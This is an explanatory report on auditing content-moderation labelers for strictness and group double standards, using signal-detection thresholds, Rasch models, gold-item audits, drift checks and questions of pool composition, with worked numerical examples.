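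Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the decision-maker should bear the burden of inaccurate classification. Their "equalized odds" standard requires the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to be the same in every group. A team that classifies one group's posts less accurately can comply only by making worse decisions about the other group or by becoming more accurate on the first, which gives it a reason to collect better data. A perfectly accurate classifier always meets this standard, but it could violate a rule that requires the same share of posts to be removed from every group.

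The weakness is that, until the better data arrive, the team must add errors in group A that help nobody in group B. An auditor can detect the problem without adding these errors by comparing both d' and thresholds between groups. A low d' still needs investigation, because the posts may be hard to judge or the labelers may be rushing through them.

Hellman instead argues that it would be discrimination to strike a different balance between false positives and false negatives for each race. For example, a jury would plainly discriminate if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but only a better-than-even chance of guilt to convict Black ones.

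American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards.

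Hellman concedes that one cannot tell from error rates alone whether a decision-maker weighs errors differently for different groups, because the rates depend on how strong the evidence is across each whole group. In the cancer example, the doctor used the same threshold for women and men and gave the two kinds of error the same relative weight. Yet the false positive rate was 44% among women, twice their false negative rate, and 24% among men, about half their false negative rate.

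Hellman thinks a gap in error rates is still a reason to investigate. The records may be biased, as arrest records are if police watch one group more closely. Or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were worse, a tool that treats leaving school early as a sign of risk disadvantages them again.

Bakalar and colleagues object to using error rates as targets in moderation, partly because easy items change the rates even though they are irrelevant to fairness. If labelers wrongly flag 100 of a group's 1,000 harmless posts, the group's false positive rate is 10%. If its members then post another 1,000 messages like "Happy birthday!" and labelers flag none of them, the rate falls to 5%, though the same 100 posts are still wrongly flagged.

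Bad actors could also exploit the target. Suppose a group writes 100 bullying posts and the platform misses 30 of them, the same rate as in other groups. Some members then post 200 blatant attacks, and the platform catches them all. The group's false negative rate drops to 10%, and the platform would have to let through 90 of the original 100 posts to bring it back to 30%. The implied threshold avoids both problems because it depends only on borderline posts.

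### Which disagreements data can settle

Even with perfect data, people with different values could disagree about how bad each error is, whether an error is worse when it affects a group that has suffered discrimination, and whether equal error rates are worth some additional errors. Measurement can show whether labelers use the same implied threshold for each group, and whether a gap in error rates comes from a double standard, poorer understanding or a different mix of posts.

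If a policy has already settled how serious each type of error is, the better way to check labelers against it is to test whether their implied thresholds are equal. A gap in their error rates is best treated as a warning. But both measures require unbiased reference answers, and some contested items may have no single correct label.

### When the errors fall on different people

In the cancer example, either error harms the same patient. In moderation, a false positive mainly harms the author, while a false negative harms readers or the target of the abuse. Bakalar and colleagues note that publishers would be best off if a spam filter blocked almost nothing, while readers would prefer an aggressive one. No k is best for both, so somebody has to decide whose interests take priority.

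A post's author and its readers may also belong to the same group. Hellman discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to judge crime-prediction tools by their costs and benefits for a minority group as a whole, including potential victims. Hellman replies that a benefit to people the tool never scored cannot make up for unfair treatment of the people it did score. If a platform wrongly removes posts in African American English but other speakers of the dialect see less abuse, that benefit would count on Huq's view, but the platform could not use it as a defense on Hellman's.

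Bakalar and colleagues want the people responsible for a product's goals and policies to choose the cost ratio k, with advice from experts and people who have experienced the harm. Engineers and labelers would then apply it. This is better than leaving k unstated, because each labeler would otherwise use their own, and a labeler who worries most about censorship will draw the line in a different place from one who worries most about harassment. But it leaves the final say with a company that neither kind of error harms directly. Publishing k would let authors and readers challenge it.

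A team can choose k by asking how many harmless posts it would be willing to remove to stop one more violation. The answer can later guide labelers' pay. It often doesn't need to be exact. In the cancer example, any k between 3 and 5 leads to the same treatment decisions.

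## Measuring how strict each labeler is

An auditor needs labelers' answers and correct answers for the same items to estimate an implied threshold. At Facebook, Bakalar and colleagues had an expert in the written policy judge some of the posts that labelers had already labeled, and treated the expert's answers as correct. They then grouped the posts by who wrote them and, for each group, calculated the threshold that would produce the labelers' error rates.

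### From error rates to an implied threshold

In the formulas below, FPR is the false positive rate (F in earlier sections) and FNR is the false negative rate (1 − H). Together they give the position of the threshold, t, and the labelers' sensitivity, d':

t = z(1 − FPR)

d' = t − z(FNR)

Here t is measured in standard deviations from the mean of the harmless posts. Turning it into a probability takes one more number, the prevalence, written q:

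k = (1 − q)/q × exp(d'²/2 − t × d')

implied threshold = 1/(1 + k)

The first factor, (1 − q)/q, is the number of harmless posts for every violating one in the whole queue. The exponential factor corrects this for posts exactly at the threshold, by dividing the height of the harmless curve there by the height of the violating curve. So k is the number of harmless posts for every violating one among the posts that labelers only just flag. Labelers who flag such posts are accepting k false positives to catch one violation, which makes k their cost ratio. (The exponent equals −d' × c, so an auditor who already has d' and the criterion location c needs only the prevalence.)

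Suppose 10% of each group's posts violate the policy:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 30% |
| t | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| d' | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| c | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| Cost ratio, k | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Implied threshold | 15% | 27% |

The labelers distinguish violations from acceptable posts about equally well in both groups, but they act as if a missed violation were 5.6 times as bad as a false positive for group A and only 2.7 times as bad for group B. If the policy sets k at 4, which means a threshold of 20%, they are too strict with group A and too lenient with group B. Because c measures distance from the neutral midpoint rather than from the policy's standard, its positive values for both groups do not mean that the labelers are too lenient with both.

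The result depends heavily on prevalence. If only 5% of group B's posts violate the policy, the same error rates imply a threshold of 15% for group B too, and they no longer suggest a double standard. The auditor therefore has to estimate prevalence separately for each group, from a random sample of the posts that labelers see. If software has already picked out suspicious posts for review, the auditor needs the prevalence in that queue.

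When one group breaks the rules less often, labelers with equal implied thresholds must demand stronger evidence before flagging its posts. An identical post could then be a violation from one author and acceptable from another. That may be defensible for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it is harder to defend for a labeler deciding whether a post breaks a written rule. An auditor should report t alongside the implied threshold. However, t is measured from the average harmless post in each group, and that average may differ between groups.

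### How many gold items it takes

Error rates estimated from a small set of gold items are imprecise, and converting them to a threshold magnifies the imprecision. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals for the example above. They assume that half of each group's gold items are violating, that all answers are independent and that the auditor knows the prevalence exactly.

| Gold items per group | Group A (true value 15%) | Group B (true value 27%) | Chance of detecting the difference |
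|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% to 32% | 9% to 60% | 14% |
| 200 | 10% to 22% | 16% to 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 12% to 18% | 22% to 34% | 97% |

An audit with 50 items per group is nearly useless for this purpose. Only 25 of the items are harmless, so labelers with a false positive rate of 5% have a 28% chance of flagging none of them, which leaves the formulas undefined without a correction. With 200 items per group, an auditor would miss this double standard more often than not, and couldn't distinguish either group's threshold from the 20% that the policy calls for. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 530 items per group.

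Few labelers will answer that many gold items, so an auditor may want to pool everyone's answers. Pooling can show whether labelers as a whole favor one group, but it hides differences between individuals. The two labelers from the first worked example, with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, have a pooled c of 0, as if both were neutral. Their pooled d' is 1.77, although each has a d' of 2.0.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

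If the violating curve is wider than the harmless one by some factor, the true cost ratio is the calculated one multiplied by that factor. If the violating curve in the example were 25% wider, the thresholds would be 12% and 23% instead of 15% and 27%. Both estimates would be off, but the ratio between the two groups' cost ratios would still be correct if the factor were the same for both groups. In that case, unequal widths affect a comparison between the groups less than a comparison with the policy's target.

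Another problem arises when some posts are obviously violating, some are obviously harmless and others are truly ambiguous. Two bell curves can't describe such a mixture, and Bakalar and colleagues warn that the estimated threshold will be wrong. The true implied threshold depends only on borderline posts, but the estimate also depends somewhat on the obvious ones. Suppose group A has 1,000 posts with the error rates in the example, and its members then post 1,000 birthday greetings that nobody flags. The estimate falls from 15% to 13%, although labelers treat every borderline post as before. If they instead post 200 blatant attacks and labelers catch them all, the estimate rises to 20%. These shifts are much smaller than the changes in the error rates themselves, but they are large enough to matter in a close comparison. Leaving the most obvious posts out of both the gold set and the prevalence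 figure reduces the problem.

Bias can also take the form of carelessness. A labeler who doesn't much mind making mistakes about one group may rush through its posts and make more errors of both kinds. If the labelers in the example answered a random fifth of group A's posts by tossing a coin, their d' would drop from 2.12 to 1.56, but their implied threshold would move only from 15% to 12%, so an auditor who looked only at thresholds would see little wrong. An auditor who also checked d' would see that it was low, but Bakalar and colleagues have no way to tell carelessness from hard posts by the answers alone. They suggest extending the method with a model that accounts for decision time. A simpler check is whether other labelers do better on the same posts, and whether they take longer over them.

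Experts have thresholds too. If an expert shares the labelers' double standard, the labelers will appear to make few errors. Having several experts answer independently reveals their differences, but not a bias they all share. The auditor can try to hide the post author's group from the experts, but the wording may reveal it, and the post may be hard to interpret without that context.

### Why the share of positive labels is a poor substitute

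Ranking labelers by how many items they flag avoids the expense of collecting correct answers, but it identifies the strictest labeler only if the labelers are equally skilled and see similar items.

In the previous section's example, labelers with an implied threshold of 20% missed 16% of violations if their d' was 2 and 31% if it was 1. Suppose one labeler of each kind works on the same queue. The one with a d' of 2 flags 30% of posts, and the one with a d' of 1 flags 39%. Both weigh the two errors the same way, but the second flags more posts, and so looks stricter, because more harmless posts seem suspicious to them. If a manager asked the second labeler to flag less, they would miss even more violations.

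According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu analyzed more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia and compared how often each radiologist diagnosed the disease with how many cases that radiologist missed. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often tended to miss more cases. If they had differed only in threshold, they would have missed fewer. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

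A difference in threshold can look like a difference in skill. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* (2026), three radiologists read chest scans for tuberculosis. The one with 22 years of experience missed 16% of the 55 patients who had the disease, while the one with 8 years missed 27%. But the more experienced radiologist also wrongly flagged 37% of patients without tuberculosis, compared with 18% for the less experienced one.

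These rates give the senior radiologist a d' of 1.31 and a c of −0.33, and the junior one a d' of 1.54 and a c of +0.16. The difference in d' could easily be chance, but the difference in c probably isn't. The senior radiologist caught more tuberculosis by needing less evidence, and there is no sign that they were better at telling who had it. With only one radiologist at each level of experience, the figures can't show whether experience generally lowers thresholds.

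### Comparing labelers who see different items

A labeler may also flag many posts because their queue contained many bad ones. The many-facet Rasch model accounts for this by estimating each item's severity and each labeler's strictness together. It doesn't require correct answers, only enough overlap in the items that labelers label.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 American crowdworkers, who answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanizing or a call for violence. Most of the questions had five possible answers, from mild to hateful. For any two neighboring answers, the model is

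log(P(more hateful answer) / P(less hateful answer)) = θ − δ − α − τ

The terms are:

- θ, how hateful the comment is
- δ, how hateful a comment must be before people tend to say yes to this question (higher for "calls for genocide" than for "disrespectful")
- α, how reluctant this labeler is to give hateful answers
- τ, how hard it is to move up to this particular answer from the one below

With a single yes-or-no question, δ and τ are the same for every comment and labeler and can be folded into the other terms, leaving

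log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − α

where p is the probability that the labeler says yes. If a labeler with an α of 0 has a 50% chance of flagging a comment, a labeler with an α of 1 has a 27% chance, and one with an α of −1 has a 73% chance.

Rasch researchers call α "severity", which can be confusing. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that raters with higher severity are less likely to see features of hate speech in a comment. A "severe" labeler in these papers is therefore what this report calls lenient. The word makes more sense for exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks.

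The estimates depend on which labelers see which comments. If two labelers have no comments in common and no chain of other labelers connects them, the data can't show whether one is stricter or just had worse comments to judge. Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker 26 comments, including six from a shared reference set. Sachdeva and Boudol report that this set has 70 comments, each labeled more than 200 times. Kennedy and colleagues sorted the other comments into groups of four that covered the range from supportive to hateful, and randomly assigned each group to four batches.

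This design distinguished strict labelers from lenient ones well. Kennedy and colleagues estimated strictness with a reliability of 94%, so only about 6% of the variation in the estimates was measurement error. The true reliability may be somewhat lower, because the model treats a worker's ten answers about one comment as independent evidence, and a worker who misreads a comment will probably get several of them wrong together. Even so, the result is strong evidence that crowdworkers differ in strictness and that 26 items each can be enough to show it, as long as each item has several graded questions.

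The model also changes what counts as good labeling. Kennedy and colleagues argue that labelers should be judged by whether each one is consistent, rather than by how often they agree, which is the measure many projects use. They argue that labelers with very different thresholds ought to disagree about the same comment, and that high agreement may only mean that several labelers share a biased view.

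The model can't detect a bias that all labelers share. If every labeler became more lenient by one unit and every comment were one unit more hateful, θ − α would be unchanged and so would the predicted answers. The estimates therefore measure each labeler's strictness only relative to the other labelers. Measuring it relative to the policy requires gold items.

The basic version also has a single α per labeler for all groups, so finding a double standard requires an extra term for each combination of labeler and group. Sachdeva and Boudol use such terms to examine language models that act as raters. The basic version also assumes that all labelers separate mild comments from hateful ones equally sharply, so the answers of a labeler with poor judgment fit the model badly. Kennedy and colleagues used signs of poor fit to remove low-quality workers. This is sensible with thousands of workers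 but risky with a dozen, because an unusual pattern may come from a labeler who understands something the others miss.

### When gold answers are scarce

Sometimes a small set of expert answers exists, but for items that the labelers never saw. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, take advantage of the fact that a classifier picks up the bias in its training labels. Their method has four steps:

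1. Train a separate model on each labeler's past decisions, so that it imitates that labeler.
2. Adjust each model's cutoffs so that the number of items it flags, divided by the number the labeler flagged, is the same for every group and every labeler.
3. Run the models on the gold items, to estimate what each labeler would have said about them.
4. Compare these predictions with the expert answers, and calculate how much the hit rate differs between groups.

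The second step includes an adjustment because a model can add its own bias, for instance by learning less about a group with few examples. Under the method's assumptions, the labeler's hit rate in each group equals the model's hit rate divided by the shared ratio, r. If r is 1 and the model flags 80% of group A's violating gold items and 60% of group B's, the labeler's estimated hit rates differ by 20 percentage points. The same approach works for false positive rates. An auditor could put both estimated rates into the formulas for the implied threshold, although Dong and colleagues measure only gaps in error rates.

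The mathematical guarantee rests on two demanding assumptions. Once the labeler's answer is known, the model's prediction must add no information about the truth, and once the prediction is known, the labeler's answer must add none. If the labeler watches a video and the model is given only the caption, the labeler's answer will contain information that the prediction lacks. If the labeler sometimes hits the wrong key, the model may smooth out these slips and be closer to the truth than the labeler was. Real labeling work will break both assumptions to some extent, so the guarantee offers limited reassurance, and the method's value depends on how well it does in tests.

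The same three researchers tested an earlier version in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, using public datasets on income, credit defaults, job promotions and hospital readmissions. Some of their simulated labelers ranked people correctly within each group but held one group to a different threshold, while others also got the ranking wrong. The gold set had 400 items from each group. The method ranked labelers from most to least biased at least as well as comparing how often each labeler said yes for each group. Both groups had the same prevalence, which is where comparing positive rates should work best. The 2024 version estimates the size of each labeler's bias, and it matched or beat the alternatives across a range of simulated biases and datasets.

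All of these labelers were simulated. The method also needs a fair number of gold items. If each group has 400 gold items and 20% are positive, there are only 80 per group to estimate a hit rate from. For a labeler who catches 95% of one group's positives and 75% of the other's, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be about 11 points. But the same gold set works for every labeler, including those who have left.

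Dong and colleagues also explain why two cheaper approaches mislead. Comparing positive rates between groups fails when prevalence differs, and people can manipulate the results. Under the National Football League's Rooney Rule, teams must interview minority candidates for senior coaching jobs, but they could comply by interviewing weak ones. Majority votes, and many statistical models that combine labels, keep any stereotype that most labelers share. Dong and colleagues prefer expert panels that deliberate more, and under less time pressure, than the people under review.

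### When a labeler's threshold drifts

All of these methods give each labeler one threshold, but thresholds can change over a working session. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that labelers became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as a hate-speech task went on. The effect was small but statistically significant. This decline looks like growing leniency, as with the factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items late in a shift, but a falling rate of positive labels alone doesn't show whether threshold or skill has changed.

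Even a small drift in t can look like a double standard if one group's posts usually arrive late in the session. In the worked example, if the labelers' t for group A drifted up by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of posts they flag would fall only from 17% to 14%, but their implied threshold would rise from 15% to 21%.

To measure drift, an auditor can put the items in random order, spread gold items evenly through the session, and calculate d' and c separately for the early and late parts. Without random order, a change in the labels may reflect only a change in the items. Repeating a few items near the end also helps, though labelers may remember them.

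Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit of preference data to detect slower changes in labelers' standards. To produce this data, a labeler compares two chatbot answers and picks the better one, and developers then train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones picked. The labeler has no threshold for saying yes, but their standard can still shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that labelers who spend long periods on distressing material start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

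Their arithmetic shows why more labels might not help. If 20% of judgments come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the whole dataset shifts by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, however large it is. Shared working conditions also make labelers' errors alike, so that each extra person adds less information. With n labelers in each team and a correlation of ρ between teammates, the number of labelers must be divided by

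1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 20.9, so 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labeling, and all of these values are illustrations. Still, when an audit pools answers from one office or contractor, the true margins of error may be several times wider than the usual calculation gives.

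Companies rarely record how labelers feel, so the proposed audit relies on indirect signs, such as the share of recent prompts about sensitive subjects, session length, and sudden changes in labels when guidelines or schedules change. The hypothesis is weaker if labels stay stable over time after the auditor accounts for topic, guideline changes and chatbot version. The most direct prediction, that a preference for validating answers grows with exposure, can be tested only with companies' internal records.

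The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan but has no results yet. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Still, recording time stamps, labeler identities and past assignments takes little effort, and without these records nobody can check for drift later.

### A few labelers or the whole pool?

Once an auditor has a threshold for each labeler, the remaining task is to find out whether the problem lies with individuals or with everyone. It helps to convert the policy's cost ratio into a target for c:

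target c = ln((1 − q)/(q × k))/d'

With a prevalence of 10%, a k of 4 and a d' of 2.12, the target c is +0.38. Suppose 40 labelers each answer 200 gold items, half of them violating. Even if all the labelers had the same threshold, chance would give their estimates of c a standard deviation of about 0.11, and about two of the 40 would fall outside the expected 95% range. An auditor should therefore retest apparent outliers on new gold items before acting.

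If most labelers are near the target of +0.38 and a few remain far from it after retesting, the problem lies with those few. If the estimates cluster tightly around 0, the whole pool is too strict. The estimates can also be widely scattered around the target, which their average would not show. To estimate how much labelers truly differ, the auditor can square the observed standard deviation, subtract the square of the standard error (0.11) and take the square root. An observed standard deviation of 0.30 would mean a true one of about 0.28.

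The same comparison works for a double standard if it uses the difference between each labeler's implied thresholds for the two groups. If a handful of labelers account for the gap, the double standard is probably their own. If nearly everyone shows it, the cause is more likely something they share, such as an ambiguous rule or unfamiliarity with one group's way of speaking.

Bakalar and colleagues recommend nudging individual labelers who are too strict or too lenient toward a better threshold. For a problem across the pool, they recommend examining the guidelines, how the company selects labelers, and whether those labelers are suitably representative.

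An auditor without gold items can find labelers who differ from their colleagues, but can't tell who is right. If most of the pool misreads a dialect, the one labeler who speaks it will look too lenient. Getting that labeler to match the others would make the labels more consistent but less accurate.

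## Choosing who labels

Whoever commissions the labels (the "requester" on crowdwork sites) decides where to recruit, which applicants pass a test and whom to dismiss. Each choice can move the pool's average threshold. Some labelers who differ from the rest never join the pool, so an audit of it can't reveal them.

### How screening moves the threshold

Suppose three kinds of applicant are equally common. All have a d' of 2, but their thresholds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The requester, who also has a d' of 2 and has a threshold of 0.5, writes the answer key for a screening test in which half the posts violate the policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that everyone gets the same impression from any given post.

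| Applicant's threshold | Score on the requester's test | True accuracy | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 84% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 81% | 7% |

A pass mark of 90% admits only the first kind. They agree perfectly with one another and with the requester, but the most accurate applicants fail. A majority vote of all the applicants would wrongly flag 16% of harmless posts, while a majority vote of those who passed wrongly flags 31%. The screen would be good if the policy treated a miss as about 2.7 times as bad as a false positive, because 0.5 would then be the best threshold. The test scores are the same either way, so the requester can't use them to check whether their threshold is right.

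Requesters often choose labelers who agree with experts or with each other. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets in which people rate arguments, found that consistency with experts was one of the main reasons for choosing labelers. In three of the datasets, researchers excluded people whose labels were inconsistent with the other labelers'. Excluding these people moves the pool toward the majority's threshold, whether that is strict or lenient.

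Screens that remove labelers who disagree with the others also raise agreement scores almost automatically. Clear rules and easy posts produce agreement too, so *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, overstates the case when it argues that high agreement requires eliminating divergent labelers or labels. Still, an auditor who sees a high score should ask how many people the team removed to get it. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that two labelers' ratings can correlate perfectly even if one always rates higher than the other, so a screen based on correlation would not detect differences in strictness.

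Requiring a high approval rating probably screens workers by earlier requesters' standards. The rating is the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), for example, admitted only workers with a rating of at least 95%. If earlier requesters rejected work that didn't match their own answers, the rating partly measures how close a worker's threshold is to theirs. There seems to be little evidence on how large this effect is.

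Some teams also remove workers who nearly always give the same answer. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, excluded such workers because the pattern suggested that they weren't paying attention. The five excluded workers whose counts it lists chose one of the four options for 65% to 72% of their answers. A very lenient labeler can produce the same pattern, and so can a careful one whose queue contains few violations. Measuring d' can distinguish these labelers from inattentive ones, because someone who ignores the posts will have a d' near 0.

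A screening test works better in two parts. One part uses clear-cut posts, whose answers several experts agree on, to check whether an applicant is careful and understands the language. The other uses borderline posts to find the applicant's threshold, and the requester can use those results to train applicants instead of rejecting them.

Even without dismissals, the most active labelers can dominate a pool. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, had 170 labelers who contributed a mean of 113.7 labels but a median of 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the labels.

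### How far identity matters

Screening labelers for agreement is more worrying if the people it removes tend to share a background. Research on labelers' identity can seem contradictory, partly because some studies measure whether one group says yes more often overall, while others measure whether it says yes more often to posts about particular people.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, looked for overall differences between demographic groups in how people labeled 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not. Six people labeled each tweet. After allowing for differences between tweets and between individual labelers, they estimated that the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.50 times as high for Black labelers as for White ones. If a White labeler had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist,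 a similar Black labeler would have an 85% chance. Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels in the model.

A large group effect and a small share of variance can both be real. The odds ratio describes how much the answer to a given tweet changes with the labeler's group. The share of variance also depends on how many labelers belong to that group and how much the tweets differ from one another. Only 35 of roughly 650 labelers in the model were Black. The natural logarithm of 5.50 is 1.70, so the group difference adds

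1.70² × 0.054 × 0.946 = 0.15

to a total variance of about 43, or 0.3%. Even if half the labelers were Black, it would add less than 2%.

Most of the tweets were so clearly sexist or harmless that a shift in threshold would rarely change the label. Averaged over all the tweets, an odds ratio of 5.50 would raise the share of "sexist" labels from 50% to only about 60%, though that is still a serious difference for an auditor. Adding a thousand clearly harmless tweets would further reduce the labelers' share of the variance, even though they would label borderline tweets the same way as before.

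The two published figures need correcting, however. The variances in the paper break down like this:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual labelers | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Randomness that the model assumes in every answer | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The 92% is the sum of the first three rows, so it includes differences between labelers. The tweets alone account for about 79%. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the remaining 8% to demographics and residual error, but that 8% matches the last row, which is the same in every model of this type. The effects of demographics aren't in the sum.

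The study's odds ratio of 5.50 for Black labelers is poor evidence that Black labelers are stricter in general. All 35 Black labelers lived in Africa, but only five White labelers did, all aged 46 or over. The model therefore had to use those five people to separate the effect of being Black from the effect of living in Africa. It gave an odds ratio of 0.06 for living in Africa. Multiplying the two unrounded ratios gives about 0.31, so the Black labelers in this study were less likely to call a tweet sexist than White Europeans of the same age, sex and education.

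There is better evidence about labelers who judge comments about their own group. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the hate-speech comments that Kennedy and colleagues had collected to estimate 4,276 labelers' thresholds separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. After accounting for how hateful a comment was, the typical Black labeler's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were 1.42 times as high when the comment targeted Black people, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. For the typical white labeler, the odds ratio was 0.97.

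Individuals within each group varied widely, and most of their personal leans were not statistically significant. But each person had judged only about six of these comments on average, too few to conclude that most had no lean. Leans also differed by political views, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. When Sachdeva and colleagues extended the analysis to eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern labelers were all significantly stricter about comments that targeted their own group, but Latino labelers were not. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) likewise found only a mild tendency of this kind, and not in every group.

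These differences may not all be differences in threshold. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a reanalysis of the same comments, interprets the racial differences as labelers giving weight to different cues in the text, and cautions against reading them as stable traits of a group. A labeler who recognizes an allusion, for example, has more evidence than one who misses it. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that labels for misogyny also varied with labelers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes.

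Labelers from different groups can also share a bias. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, recruited 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups. Each person saw 14 portraits, a man and a woman from every group, and guessed each subject's income on a slider from low to high. The subject's ethnicity had a large effect on the guesses (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the labeler's ethnicity made no significant difference on average. The combination of the two had an effect of 0.14. Subjects who seemed to have higher status received higher income estimates (a correlation of 0.77).

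The study can't show which guesses were wrong, because nobody knew what the people in the portraits earned, but it does show that a perfectly balanced pool can still give systematically different labels to different groups. A shared stereotype could affect moderation too. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that novice labelers flagged more hate speech against groups they saw as competent.

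Recruiting people with relevant experience may not change the labels either. Munir and colleagues had 104 people rate the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, and recruited half of the people for their direct experience of the subject. These labelers found the posts more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.61). The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

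A short conversation with a chatbot about the labeler's own life, held before labeling began, changed the ratings. Among labelers who had it, 17.3% of ratings were "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the control group. Agreement fell from 0.11 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had picked posts likely to divide people, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. They acknowledge that some labelers may have guessed the study's purpose, but argue that this would have made their answers more alike.

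### Is disagreement an error?

Munir and colleagues regard this fall in agreement as a success because they want labels to reflect different people's readings. It would be a failure for a team that wants everyone to apply the same definition.

The first reason to treat disagreement as error is fairness to people who post. A platform that publishes a rule should apply it the same way whichever moderator sees the post. People can appeal a decision only if there is a correct answer, and critics can challenge one written rule much more easily than the private standards of several hundred labelers. Some disagreement also has mundane causes. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) mentions misinterpretation, and *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) lists overlapping categories, which better guidelines can fix.

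The opposing view, called perspectivism, is that two people can read the same post differently without either being wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes research in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to judge how one sentence bears on another, and the disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. If careful readers stay divided 60 to 40, a single label hides the 40% who disagreed. A written policy has the same problem, because somebody has to decide what a word like "degrading" covers, and the answer key then contains that person's reading.

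A single label also tends to exclude the same people's views each time. Suppose 20% of labelers recognize a coded insult, perhaps because it targets their own group. A majority vote of five randomly chosen labelers flags it 6% of the time, and a vote of eleven only 1% of the time. The minority understood the post better, so the majority vote is a problem even for someone who wants one correct answer.

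The choice depends on what the labels are for. A platform deciding whether a post breaks its rules needs one answer, so treating disagreement as possible error is the better default. The same applies to a scan being checked for cancer, though keeping a record of the doctors' disagreement may help show which scans are uncertain. If the aim is to learn how people react, such as which of two chatbot answers they prefer or whether a joke offends them, the spread of answers is the result, and a single label discards part of it.

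Some policies combine the two, such as a rule against posts that members of the targeted group would find humiliating. Members of the group can report their reactions, and a policy expert can use these as evidence to reach a single verdict on whether the post breaks the rule. Asking labelers to explain a sample of their disagreements also helps separate errors, such as overlooking a sentence, from cases where labelers understood the post and the rule in the same way but still disagree. The policy's owner may need to decide those cases.

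### Does a representative pool settle it?

The people available for online work may differ from the population a classifier will serve, a problem that a representative pool avoids. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that models of offensive language performed worse when they learned from unrepresentative labelers. Its remedy, borrowed from opinion surveys, is to collect the characteristics that affect people's answers, compare the labelers with census figures, and give more weight to underrepresented groups. This weighting made the models' probabilities more accurate without new labels, although the benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

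But somebody still has to choose the population. A platform's users, a country's adults and the people whom a post targets may label the same post differently. In the coded-insult example, the majority vote would miss the insult even if the pool matched the population exactly. The portrait study shows that a balanced pool can keep a shared stereotype, and a representative one can too. Matching on demographics also can't capture every division, since *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found some polarization that no grouping of the labelers could explain.

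A representative pool of labelers suits questions about how a population reacts. Labelers applying a written policy need to know the rule and understand the people they are judging, and a cross-section of the public may do neither.

The choice of pool also matters more for some uses than for others. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on two collections of paired chatbot answers. Switching pools changed the majority label for 23.6% of items in one collection and 30.5% in the other, yet both pools ranked the chatbots in the same order. Someone who only wants to rank a few systems might not notice the difference, but it affects a classifier because the classifier learns from the individual labels.

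### Language models as labelers

Replacing human labelers with a single language model removes the bias that arises when strict labelers happen to receive more of one group's posts. But the model has its own threshold, which may depend on whom a post is about.

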